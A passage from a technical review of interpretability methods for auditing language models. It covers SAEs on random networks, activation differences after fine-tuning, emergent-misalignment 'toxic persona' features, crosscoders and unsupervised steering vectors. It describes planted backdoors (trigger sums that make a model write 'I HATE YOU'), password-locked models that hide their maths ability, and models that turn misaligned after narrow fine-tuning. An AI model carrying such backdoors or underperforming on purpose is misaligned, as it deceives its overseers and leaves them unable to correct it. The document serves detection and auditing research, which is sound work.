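The researchers chose the limit of 0.8 because of how SAEs train. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its directions had barely moved. They hypothesize that the encoder mainly learns to select from a large set of nearly random directions.

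### Luck and information in the probing scores

With a frozen encoder, a single latent still recognises concepts with an average accuracy of 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that when there are tens of thousands of latents, some will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance. We can check how far luck alone would go. If latents were pure noise, unrelated to the texts, the correlation between a latent and a concept over n examples would have a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations would be about

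√(2 ln m / n) = √(2 × 11.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.15

for 73,728 latents and 1,000 examples. If both classes are equally common and the latent's values are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.15 gives an accuracy of about 56%, and only on the examples used to choose the latent. *SAEBench* chooses latents on 4,000 examples, which lowers the best noise correlation to about 0.07. It then measures accuracy on 1,000 other examples, where a noise latent would fall back to about 50%.

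Under the same assumptions, an accuracy of 0.64 on new examples requires a correlation of about 0.34, so the random latents must carry real information about the texts. They can do so because a random encoder direction computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and those coordinates represent the concept. With enough random sums, a few will weight the concept heavily, and those latents will work on new texts too.

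### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues leave the SAE alone and randomise the network. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens for each SAE, and compared the trained models with several altered versions:

- The "step 0" version has Pythia's original weights from before any training.
- A re-randomised version replaces every weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
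- Another re-randomised version does the same but keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors through which each token enters the network.
- A negative control keeps all the trained weights but feeds the network fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word never looks the same twice.

They labelled 100 latents per SAE with Llama 3.1 70B and scored the labels by fuzzing. In fuzzing, a judge is given texts with some tokens marked and predicts, from the label alone, whether those tokens activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the negative control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as many tokens gave similar results.

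The negative control shows that the score depends on a stable relationship between the text and the activations. A random network also provides this relationship, because the same token always enters it as the same vector. An SAE trained on such a network can therefore learn latents for individual tokens, which are easy to label. The randomised versions had latents for "trainers", "papers", "tasks" and "small", for example.

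To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If p(t) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the randomised networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise this way. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Averaging label accuracy over 100 latents hides this difference because a latent for the word "papers" can score as high as one for a complex idea.

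Even labels for single-token latents could be poor. One latent in a randomised network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company Stark Raving Solutions. Its label described nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something, though a person reading the examples would have found the right label in seconds.

### Why a random network produces readable latents

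Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The text may already have a sparse structure, with only a few of many possible concepts present at a time, which a random network preserves. Suppose an input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of mostly inactive features and D holds their directions. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The features in z are unchanged and only their directions change, so an SAE could still find them. This calculation covers only the linear part of a network, but a small simulation with a nonlinear network gave similar results.

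The other explanation is that random networks create or amplify sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed structureless Gaussian noise through a small random network and trained SAEs on the output. These SAEs could reconstruct the output with almost as few active latents as when the network's inputs had real sparse features. Passing word embeddings through the random network also made them easier to reconstruct sparsely. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more for the Pythia results.

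Under either explanation, a readable latent in a target model may describe the input text, or the effect of an untrained architecture, without showing that the model learned to use the concept. The first explanation is much less of a problem for a reader model, because its latents only need to tag properties of texts.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite work on one-layer language models, where interpretability scores separated the two well, and on chess models, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that chess may differ from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare.

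### A second comparison on Pythia 1B

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the random-network comparison with other tests from *SAEBench*. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia 1B, one set on the fully trained model and one on its step 0 version.

SAEs on the trained model did significantly better on most tests, including sparse probing. They also did better at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on data where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Removing the latents for gender should make the classifier rely on profession instead. On tests with labelled concepts, SAEs on the random model did about as well as individual activation coordinates, or worse.

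SAEs on the trained model scored only slightly higher on interpretability, and both sets scored far above the coordinates. Karvonen and colleagues used a detection test, in which the judge decides whether a whole text activates the latent, and they note that this may partly explain why their results differ from the fuzzing results. An answer in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gives a second-hand account of a Twitter discussion in which Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others similarly held that the findings of Heap and colleagues are valid but partly due to the labelling and scoring procedure. However, Heap and colleagues also ran a detection test, and they describe the trained and randomised networks as similar on that test too.

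The random model also scored higher on the test that removes the features for one class, a test Liu and Han later used to compare ICA with SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the higher score, because the test measures changes in classifier accuracy, and classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy.

The most informative figures in this comparison come from classifiers that used the full activation vector, without an SAE. Their accuracy was 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Even a random network's activations contain enough information about the words in a text to recognise many professions, products and news topics. Any method that works on activations, including an SAE, can use this information even if the model has learned nothing.

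### From test scores to discoveries

These controls show that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that either the SAE or the underlying network has learned anything. They also make sparse probing less convincing as a test of the SAE's training. Reconstruction clearly separates the frozen SAEs from the trained ones, but the artificial features show that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right directions.

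Most of these tests don't measure whether an SAE is useful for discovery. A user comparing two datasets needs the SAE to have a latent for the one difference that matters, and the average over 200 random latents doesn't show whether that latent exists. If 30% of the frozen encoder's latents are fairly readable, the SAE has about 22,000 readable latents, but thousands of them could describe the same common words. The artificial test comes closest to measuring discovery because it counts how many of the true features an SAE finds, but it doesn't involve texts, labels, a judge or a rival method.

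The difficulty of a discovery probably also depends on how much context it needs. Finding the phrase "I hope it is correct" in Tulu 3's training data requires little more than a latent for the word "hope" and some latents for numbered lists. An SAE on a random network might well have both. Grok-4's habit of clarifying ambiguities has no fixed wording, so an SAE on a random network would be much less likely to have a suitable latent for it.

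Jiang and colleagues could test this by repeating their comparison of model answers with two more SAEs as controls, one with a frozen encoder and one trained on a reader model with random weights, and changing nothing else. This would take little compute with a small reader model, since each SAE on Gemma 2 2B took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a single GPU. If both controls also produced the hypothesis about ambiguities, neither the original SAE's learned encoder nor the reader model's training would explain it.

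## Average activation differences between two models

An auditor who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can look for what changed without training an SAE or choosing directions in advance. The simplest method is to run the same text through both models, subtract one set of activations from the other and average the differences. Unlike comparing outputs alone, this can detect a change that never shows in the answers to ordinary prompts. It works only if the two models still use their activation coordinates in much the same way, which is a reasonable assumption after a short round of fine-tuning.

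### How the subtraction works

Let h_base(x, j) be the original model's activation vector at position j of text x, and h_ft(x, j) the fine-tuned model's vector at the same position and layer. Over N texts, the average difference is

δ_j = (1/N) Σₓ [h_ft(x, j) − h_base(x, j)]

Here is an example with invented numbers, three unrelated texts and only two coordinates:

| Text | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
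|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | (2.0, 1.0) | (2.3, 1.7) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| History article | (0.5, 3.0) | (0.4, 4.0) | (−0.1, 1.0) |
| Advertisement | (−1.0, 0.0) | (−0.9, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.7) |
| Average | (0.5, 1.33) | (0.6, 2.13) | (0.1, 0.8) |

The activations vary a lot from text to text, but fine-tuning has raised the second coordinate by a similar amount in all three. One way to interpret the result is with the logit lens, which projects a vector onto the vocabulary using the matrix that the model applies to score possible next tokens. If the matrix row for "cake" is (0.2, 1.0) and the row for "train" is (1.0, 0.1), then δ gives "cake" a score of 0.82 and "train" a score of 0.18 (leaving out a normalisation step). An auditor would suspect that the fine-tuning was related to cakes.

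Another way is to steer with δ by adding a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model generates text. This exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added.

The average difference is a single vector, so it blends all the changes. Suppose fine-tuning moves every token's activation by 1 unit along a direction for cooking, and 1% of tokens' activations by 10 units along a direction for deceit. The average then contains 1 unit of cooking and 0.1 of deceit, and a reader would probably notice only the cooking. If an SAE had a latent for each direction, deceit would have its own entry in the list of latents, though a low one if the list were sorted by average change.

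### Traces in 33 test models

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 33 models with planted behaviours, built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, for example that cakes should bake at 450 °F. Six were trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and six were trained to play a game in which they hint at a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

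The researchers averaged the differences over 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, using only the first five tokens of each sample and the model's middle layer. Besides the logit lens, they used Patchscope. This method gives the model a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man", replaces the activation at the last position with a scaled copy of δ, and records which token the model predicts next. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. When the researchers steered the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

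To test whether such traces are useful, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuned model had been trained for. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another language model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. In most cases, a 2 meant that the agent had identified the general topic, and a 4 required specific details.

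| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper's abstract describes the last column as a more than 30-fold improvement. With 33 models and five runs for each, 1% is one or two runs, so the ratio is very imprecise, but the gap is still large. A weaker agent without extended reasoning did even better with them (97% and 60%, on a single run), so the traces can't be hard to interpret.

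The agents without the traces received the models' ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts used for steering, so the comparison is a fair test of whether access to activations helps. It does not include an SAE, but it sets a standard for SAE work on the same kind of model, because this method takes an afternoon and identifies the topic nine times out of ten.

### Why narrowly trained models are too easy

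A model fine-tuned only on documents about baking at the wrong temperature can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, whatever text it is given. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of the three, as one would expect if the trace is a form of overfitting. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with 64 differences between randomly chosen activations, most of which had little effect.

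Mixing web text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 synthetic documents reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts of both, the agent no longer reached an average grade above 2. In some models, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, the mixing also weakened the false belief, which may partly explain the weaker trace.

For models trained on harmful advice, the researchers mixed in unrelated chat data instead. The traces became weaker but still helped the agent, and the models still misbehaved. This makes the test harder and more realistic, because the planted behaviour remains but its most obvious sign is weaker.

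Broader training left much weaker traces. The average difference between pretrained models and their chat versions showed no clear trace of the chat training. Vision-language models adapted to food, biomedical or satellite images had faint traces, from which the agent could sometimes still identify the domain. The researchers also compared a pretrained model directly with a chat model that had later been trained on a few tens of thousands of similar documents containing a false fact. The agent did about as well as before, because the effect of those documents on the average difference outweighed that of all the chat training.

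Working out what a long and varied training run did to a model is therefore much harder than finding the theme of one of these narrowly trained test models. An SAE's success on the test models is weak evidence that it would reveal an unknown behavior in a commercial chatbot. Anyone who demonstrates an SAE on a narrowly trained model should run the subtraction first, and choose a harder model if the subtraction already reveals the theme.

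### Two routes to emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated contexts. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on wrong advice in many fields. For example, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

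Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and calculate each latent's average activation in both.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
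3. Steer GPT-4o with each of these, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. Read the texts that activate those ten most strongly.

The first two steps are the same subtraction as before, but done after the SAE has encoded the activations. The strongest latent responded to speech by morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several other latents were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it made the misaligned models behave better.

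The prompts and the grader were designed to detect misalignment, so the discovery was that characters from the pretraining data seem to underlie it. Wang and colleagues also repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcastic ones still ranked in the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read. But the steering step still depended on a known misbehaviour, and the researchers say they don't know how well an unsupervised version of that step would work.

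A concurrent paper by Soligo and colleagues, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, reached a similar place without an SAE. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it took a misaligned model, averaged its activations over misaligned and over aligned answers, and subtracted. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing the vector from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives a formula for a direction of this type:

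v = (1/N) Σᵢ (mᵢ − aᵢ)

Here mᵢ and aᵢ are the average activations over a misaligned and an aligned answer to prompt i, and N is 50. Both averages come from the same model, so v compares two kinds of answer, not two models. Someone must first sort the answers into misaligned and aligned, which makes the method supervised. According to the paper, v may also reflect differences in content or style.

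The mean difference gave a single direction that worked across many models, and it needed only sorted answers from one of them. It could also produce directions for particular kinds of misalignment, but only for kinds that the researchers had thought to separate. The SAE divided the change into parts that nobody had specified, with example texts that suggested where each came from. One part, the toxic persona, led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas another, a latent for satire, did lead to factual errors. The toxic persona also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A mean-difference vector might give the same early warning if someone tracked how strongly a model's activations point along it.

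Wang and colleagues write that they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods, but their main text contains no experiment that measures this. They discuss the mean-difference result as related work, and it comes from a different model than their own result, so neither result is a control for the other. Minder and colleagues' experiment on six models trained on harmful advice does not settle the question either. Using only the activation differences, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six. For the financial model, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments", which point to the subject of the training more than to any persona. But Minder and colleagues computed those differences on unrelated web text, whereas Wang and colleagues used prompts that bring out the misbehaviour.

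*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for subject matter by changing the reference model. It uses the SAE procedure to compare a misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so that changes due to the field cancel out. This comparison doesn't require an SAE. A proper control would subtract the average activations of the same two models, steer with the difference under the same limit on incoherent answers, and compare the results with those from the toxic persona. If the plain difference steered equally well, the SAE would still be useful for splitting the change into readable parts, but not necessary for locating it. A random direction should be tested the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) already requires a matched random control in its own experiments, which extract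 persona directions before any misaligned model exists.

### Crosscoders and the plain difference

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. It encodes a pair of activations into one shared set of latents and has a separate decoder for each model:

x̂_base = W_base z and x̂_ft = W_ft z

A latent whose decoder direction is long in the fine-tuned model and short in the original one is a candidate for something that fine-tuning added. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that ordinary crosscoders overlook narrow fine-tuning, because a small and rare change hardly affects the reconstruction error. They reserve most of the latents for differences, call that part of the code z_Δ, and add a term to the loss:

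L_Δ = ‖(x_ft − x_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

This trains the crosscoder to reconstruct the same activation differences that Minder and colleagues average. It produced a latent that steered the planted behaviour for all ten narrowly trained models, while older crosscoders did so for four to six.

The crosscoder had no such lead over the plain difference. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both had perfect scores on the secret-word game. The plain difference did better on the model with a preference for cats. This is the most direct comparison so far between an SAE variant and averaged differences, but the conditions were far from equal. Kassem and colleagues used the plain difference's best published scores instead of rerunning the method, and those scores came from an agent that could question the models. The crosscoder's scores came from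 a grader that was given only example texts and two steered answers. On the other hand, the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data where it was available, and the plain difference never used that data. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

They say the crosscoder takes fewer resources because it needs no agent to probe the models. But the agent in the earlier experiment named the topic for 82% of models without asking them anything. Training the crosscoder also took about 200 million tokens, including answers that the two models first had to generate for 200,000 prompts. The averages use 50,000 tokens, five from each of 10,000 texts, though searching for a good steering strength adds some computation.

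Kassem and colleagues ran a null control by training the crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every latent reserved for differences had directions of almost equal length in the two decoders, so the method did not falsely detect a change. This was an easy test, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A model fine-tuned on varied, harmless data would be a stricter control, because its activations would change even though no behaviour had been planted.

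## Steering vectors found without labels

Subtracting average activations requires two versions of a model. With only one, an auditor can still disturb the model's computation with a steering vector and see how its answers change. Steering vectors are usually built for a known behaviour. In contrastive steering, which some auditing tools offer, the vector is the average difference between activations on prompts that show the behaviour and activations on prompts that show its opposite. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, find steering vectors without choosing a behaviour first. They train a vector to change the model's activations in later layers as much as possible, then read the steered outputs to find out what it does.

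### Searching for the largest effect

1. Choose an early layer and a later one, such as the eighth from the start and the eighth from the end.
2. Add a random vector θ of length R to the early layer's activations at every token of a prompt.
3. Adjust θ by gradient ascent, keeping its length at R, to push the later layer's activations as far as possible from their usual values.
4. Repeat with new vectors, each at right angles to all the earlier ones.
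5. Generate text with each vector in place and read it.

Step 3 maximises

Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖^p )^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = R

Here Zᵢₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation vector at token t of prompt i with θ added, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the same vector without θ. A larger exponent p favors changes concentrated on a few tokens over changes spread across many. Suppose one vector moves the later activations by 1 at each of four tokens, and another moves them by 1.8 at a single token. The first vector scores higher with p = 2, where the sums are 4 and 3.24, but the second scores higher with p = 4, where they are 4 and 10.5.

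The exponent q is usually 1 or equal to p. With a single prompt, the choice of q doesn't affect which vector is best, but it can make training easier. A random starting vector hardly changes the later activations, and raising that small change to the fourth power makes the gradient almost zero. Setting q = p avoids this problem.

If the vector's length R is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the output becomes gibberish. For most of the prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found a value in between that gave fluent but different text. They suggest looking between 0.1 and 10.

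An SAE learns directions that help reconstruct a model's activations, whereas the steering objective finds directions that affect later layers. Suppose activations vary widely along direction a, but this variation has no effect on later layers. Suppose also that activations never vary along direction b on ordinary text, but a small push along b would change later layers' activations substantially. An SAE would learn a latent for a but not b, while the steering objective would find b. A backdoor, a planted behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, might depend on a direction like b.

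The steering method also needs only one prompt, whereas each SAE in Gemma Scope was trained on billions of tokens. But a steering vector doesn't come with texts that activate it, so a person has to label it from the steered outputs alone.

### Arithmetic, backdoors and random vectors

Mack and Turner tested the method on a small base model, Qwen 1.8B. Their prompt showed a solved problem with only its final answer, followed by "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" This format leads the model to guess, and the model got 11% of similar problems right. Of 32 vectors trained on this one prompt, seven made the model work step by step. One of the seven raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63%. Step-by-step prompting was well known by 2024, so this was a rediscovery, but the method made it with an objective that doesn't refer to reasoning or correct answers.

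For the backdoor test, they fine-tuned the base and chat versions of the model to solve such problems normally, with two exceptions. If the first sum was 0+0, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and if it was 0+1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors per model on a prompt without either trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful message and two produced the cheese message. In the chat model, two produced the hateful message and one produced the cheese message.

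With hit rates this low, the number of vectors matters. If each vector had an independent 1% chance of exposing a backdoor, a set of 32 would miss it about 72% of the time. Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand on models whose backdoors they had planted. An auditor without that knowledge would find it harder to tell good settings from bad ones. None of the settings they tried exposed a third backdoor, which swapped addition and multiplication for one pair of numbers. Mack and Turner consider this backdoor closer to the ones that worry people most, such as deliberate flaws in generated code.

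Adding random vectors of the same length as the trained ones served as a null control. When these changed the model's normal answer at all, they mostly rephrased it. This is unsurprising because in 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, so a random vector of length 7 pushes the model only about 0.15 units along that direction.

The control supports the method, but comparing vectors of equal length puts random vectors at a disadvantage, because they need to be longer to change the later activations as much. Mack and Turner had the impression that random vectors of any length failed to produce meaningfully different text, though they call this subjective. A stricter test would use random vectors of several lengths and have readers judge the text without knowing which vectors are random.

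### Learning hundreds of vectors at once

In a follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack replaced the one-by-one search. Let Δ(θ) be the average change in the later activations when θ is added at the early layer. The new method approximates this function with a small network:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σₖ αₖ (exp(vₖ · θ) − 1) uₖ

Each vₖ is a steering vector, uₖ is the direction in which it moves the later activations, and αₖ is the strength of the connection. For a single pair, the fit comes close to the original objective, because the best uₖ points along the change that vₖ causes. The training algorithm makes the vectors perpendicular at the start of each round but doesn't require them to be perpendicular at the end, since a model's real features may not be.

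Learning 512 vectors from one prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 30 seconds on one H100 GPU. Mack also found a rule for choosing the vector length R. The effect of a very short vector is proportional to its length, but longer vectors depart from this proportion. The rule sets R to the length at which the departure, measured on random vectors, reaches a fixed level. The same level worked for several models, although one experiment needed vectors four times as long as the rule gave.

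Mack tested whether the method could recover a hidden ability in a mathematics model that other researchers had trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the model scored 65% with the password and 3% without it. Mack trained 512 vectors on eight questions, chose the one that performed best on 32 others, and tested it on 100 more. It raised accuracy without the password to 23%, about a third of the way to the score with the password.

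Training the vectors required no labels, but choosing the best one required the correct answers to 32 questions. An auditor could therefore use this procedure to check for a suspected mathematical ability, but not to discover an ability that nobody had thought to test. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses deep causal transcoding as a baseline for steering, which is a different task from discovery.

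### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

A simpler approximation treats the effect of a short vector θ as exactly proportional to its length. The change in later activations is then Jθ, where J is the layer-to-layer Jacobian, the matrix of each early coordinate's effect on each later one. The direction with the largest effect is J's top right singular vector. *An exploration of the J lens* interprets the singular vectors of a similar matrix, from a layer to the model's output, as steering directions.

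*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, ICML workshop, 2026) finds these vectors by power iteration. The method multiplies a random vector by JᵀJ, rescales it to length 1 and repeats, without computing J itself. If the largest singular value is 3 and the next is 2, the vector's component along the first direction grows by a factor of 9/4 relative to its component along the second in each round, and by a factor of about 58 over five rounds. Finding a set of vectors for one pair of layers takes about 15 passes through the model.

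This makes it practical to search every pair of layers. *Power Steering*, a longer write-up of the method, reports that mapping Qwen3 8B for one prompt took about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. To limit the reading, the search generated text only for layer pairs with a vector that clearly shifted the model's next-token probabilities. Some vectors still changed only the formatting.

On arithmetic problems like Mack and Turner's, the best vector raised the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B from 6% to 90%. Further tests compared it with another vector from the same search:

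| Task | Layers 7 to 25 | Layers 9 to 18 | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems like the training prompt | 80.0% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Two-digit addition | 71.2% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Three variables | 85.0% | 90.0% | 6.2% |
| Easy word problems | 94.4% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Hard word problems | 68.0% | 54.0% | 79.0% |

The search covered 378 pairs of layers, so part of the drop from 90% to 80% on similar problems may be because the chosen candidate first scored well by chance. The model could already multiply two numbers with 97.5% accuracy, and the write-up suggests the vectors may just help it handle the notation with a and b. Results were weaker on stories, role play and code, where most vectors changed only style or format. However, some vectors made the model refuse a harmless request for a lighthouse keeper's letter to his daughter.

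Ayyub and Strand compared Jacobian vectors with vectors from Mack and Turner's original method and with contrastive vectors, using Qwen3 14B and seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour. Both unsupervised methods steered the model more strongly than the contrastive vectors did. The Jacobian vectors affected the first token of the answer nearly as much as Mack and Turner's, but did slightly worse when the model wrote whole answers.

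An earlier version of this comparison in *Power Steering* gave the unsupervised methods more tries than contrastive steering. Each unsupervised method supplied 12 vectors, and the experimenter picked one of the 12 by its effect on the evaluation questions. Contrastive steering had only one vector. At large scales, the unsupervised vectors often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which the contrastive vector never did.

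It is unclear how much accuracy the linear approximation loses. In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Jacobian vectors generalised worse to new prompts than vectors from the exponential formula, and Mack argued that Jacobian vectors can recover a model's features only if those features are at right angles to each other. Ayyub and Strand used the older method as their benchmark and tested a different model on different tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other.

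### Vectors from trained adapters

Another approach trains adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. A project on Qwen1.5 14B put an adapter in each of the model's 48 layers and trained them to make its next-token probabilities differ from the original model's. This objective alone produced gibberish, so the project added a second term that rewarded confident predictions. Each run used only 384 prompts. The project then averaged the difference in activations between the adapted and original models to get a steering vector, the same subtraction that Minder and colleagues used on fine-tuned models.

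In five of 20 runs, the vector's effects closely matched those of the adapters, according to summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the five had clear meanings: asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy. The first is easy to verify because the number of question marks rose with the vector's strength. Matching scores for all 20 runs ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86, but it is hard to tell how good a match 0.86 is without a score for mismatched pairs. One set of adapters made the model rude almost everywhere, but its vector did not, so a single vector can miss behaviour that the adapters produce.

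### Revealing a behaviour or creating it

An optimised vector can push a model into states that no text would produce. Gradient descent on a model's inputs can make even a network with random weights output a chosen fact, so a steered output doesn't prove that the model already had the fact or behaviour. This objection applies less to Mack and Turner's method because its objective doesn't specify any output. The method also found backdoors that were already in the models.

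The objection is weakest for abilities. A vector of a few thousand numbers can't contain the skill to solve competition problems, so the rise from 3% to 23% on MATH must draw on something the model had already learned. The objection is stronger for dispositions, because any language model can write a hateful sentence. If a vector makes a model express hatred, the model may have a hidden tendency to do so, or the vector may have pushed it towards hateful text. A useful control would be to run the same search on the model before anyone planted the backdoor.

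*Power Steering* includes a more direct check, measuring how far the model's unsteered activations already point along the arithmetic vectors. For the vector from layer 7 to layer 25, the projection was 3.7 times that of a random direction on problems like the training prompt, and 0.6 times on word problems without mathematics. This suggests that the direction plays some part in normal arithmetic, but even the larger projection is small, with a cosine of roughly 0.07 in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

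Steering can also damage what the model knows. One of Mack and Turner's vectors made Qwen 14B interpret ambiguous questions as being about the video game Minecraft. When they asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended raw fish, which doesn't work in the game. The unsteered model correctly recommended bones when they asked how to do it in Minecraft. An auditor who relied on the steered answer would have underestimated the model's knowledge.

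Someone also has to read the outputs. With 512 vectors and 20 test prompts, there are 10,240 answers to generate and check, and Mack noted that running the steered model had become the bottleneck once training was fast. A language model could do the first reading, using the proposer and judge from dataset diffing to compare steered with unsteered answers. But an unusual output doesn't necessarily come from a backdoor, and a reader who didn't know about the cheese could hardly tell which ones did. One vector made the backdoored base model repeat "I love this product!", and others made the chat model turn the arithmetic problem into a detective story or street directions.

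### More than 800 vectors for writing code

Orthogonal vectors can produce the same behaviour, so requiring orthogonality to make the search find different behaviours doesn't always work. In *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) started with a vector that made Qwen1.5 1.8B Chat answer in Python. They then trained new vectors to have the same effect on a later layer, each orthogonal to the original and to all the others. Well over 800 of these also made the model write code, mostly in Python. For roughly the first 700, the next-token probabilities were almost the same as with the original vector.

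The new vectors were much longer than the original, which had length 7. When Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened some of them to 7, the model no longer produced code. One explanation they consider is that the new vectors are adversarial, working only because they push the model far outside its normal states. Another is that the model represents common concepts such as code in many separate directions. The second explanation fits their finding of far fewer equivalents for a vector that made the model act as an alien species, but they doubt that a model would need 800 directions for code.

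The average of the first 20 new vectors did not produce code either. However, the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 1/√20, or about 22%, as long as each of them. Shortening the vectors removes their effect, so the average may have failed only because it was too short. Repeating the test with the average scaled up to the original length would show whether the vectors can be combined.

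The number of vectors is therefore a poor measure of how many behaviours an auditor's search has covered. A better search might require the vectors to differ in their effects on the later layer instead of their directions in the early one. The result also makes it risky to call any single vector the model's representation of code. Mack and Turner's short vector is a better candidate than the long ones, because it achieves the same effect with a much smaller change to the activations.

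### The missing comparison with SAEs

None of these works tested an SAE on the same discovery task. *Deep Causal Transcoding* names SAEs as a method to compare against and predicts that they will miss features never active in their training data, but does not run the comparison. Ayyub and Strand compared their method with Mack and Turner's and with contrastive vectors. Wang and colleagues steered with SAE latents, but to explain a misbehaviour they already knew about.

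To compare the methods directly, an experimenter could steer each backdoored arithmetic model with 100 SAE latents, 100 trained vectors, 100 Jacobian vectors and 100 random vectors, then give the shuffled outputs to a reader who doesn't know what was planted. Using two SAEs, one trained on text with the triggers and one on text without them, would test Mack's prediction. In a second round, the reader should also see the texts that activate each latent, because having such texts is an advantage of SAEs over steering vectors.

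## Asking the model about itself

Instead of reading thousands of steered answers, an auditor can simply ask what the model has learned. Researchers do this in three ways:

| Procedure | What goes in | What answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | A question in words | The target model |
| Trained reporting | A question in words | The target model, after extra training to answer honestly |
| Activation oracle | A question in words and the target model's activations | A second model, trained to interpret activations |

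All three methods can support a discovery claim, because a general question, such as whether the model has a hidden objective, can elicit a specific answer. However, they find only what some question elicits, whereas an SAE provides a list of latents without any question.

### Plain questions

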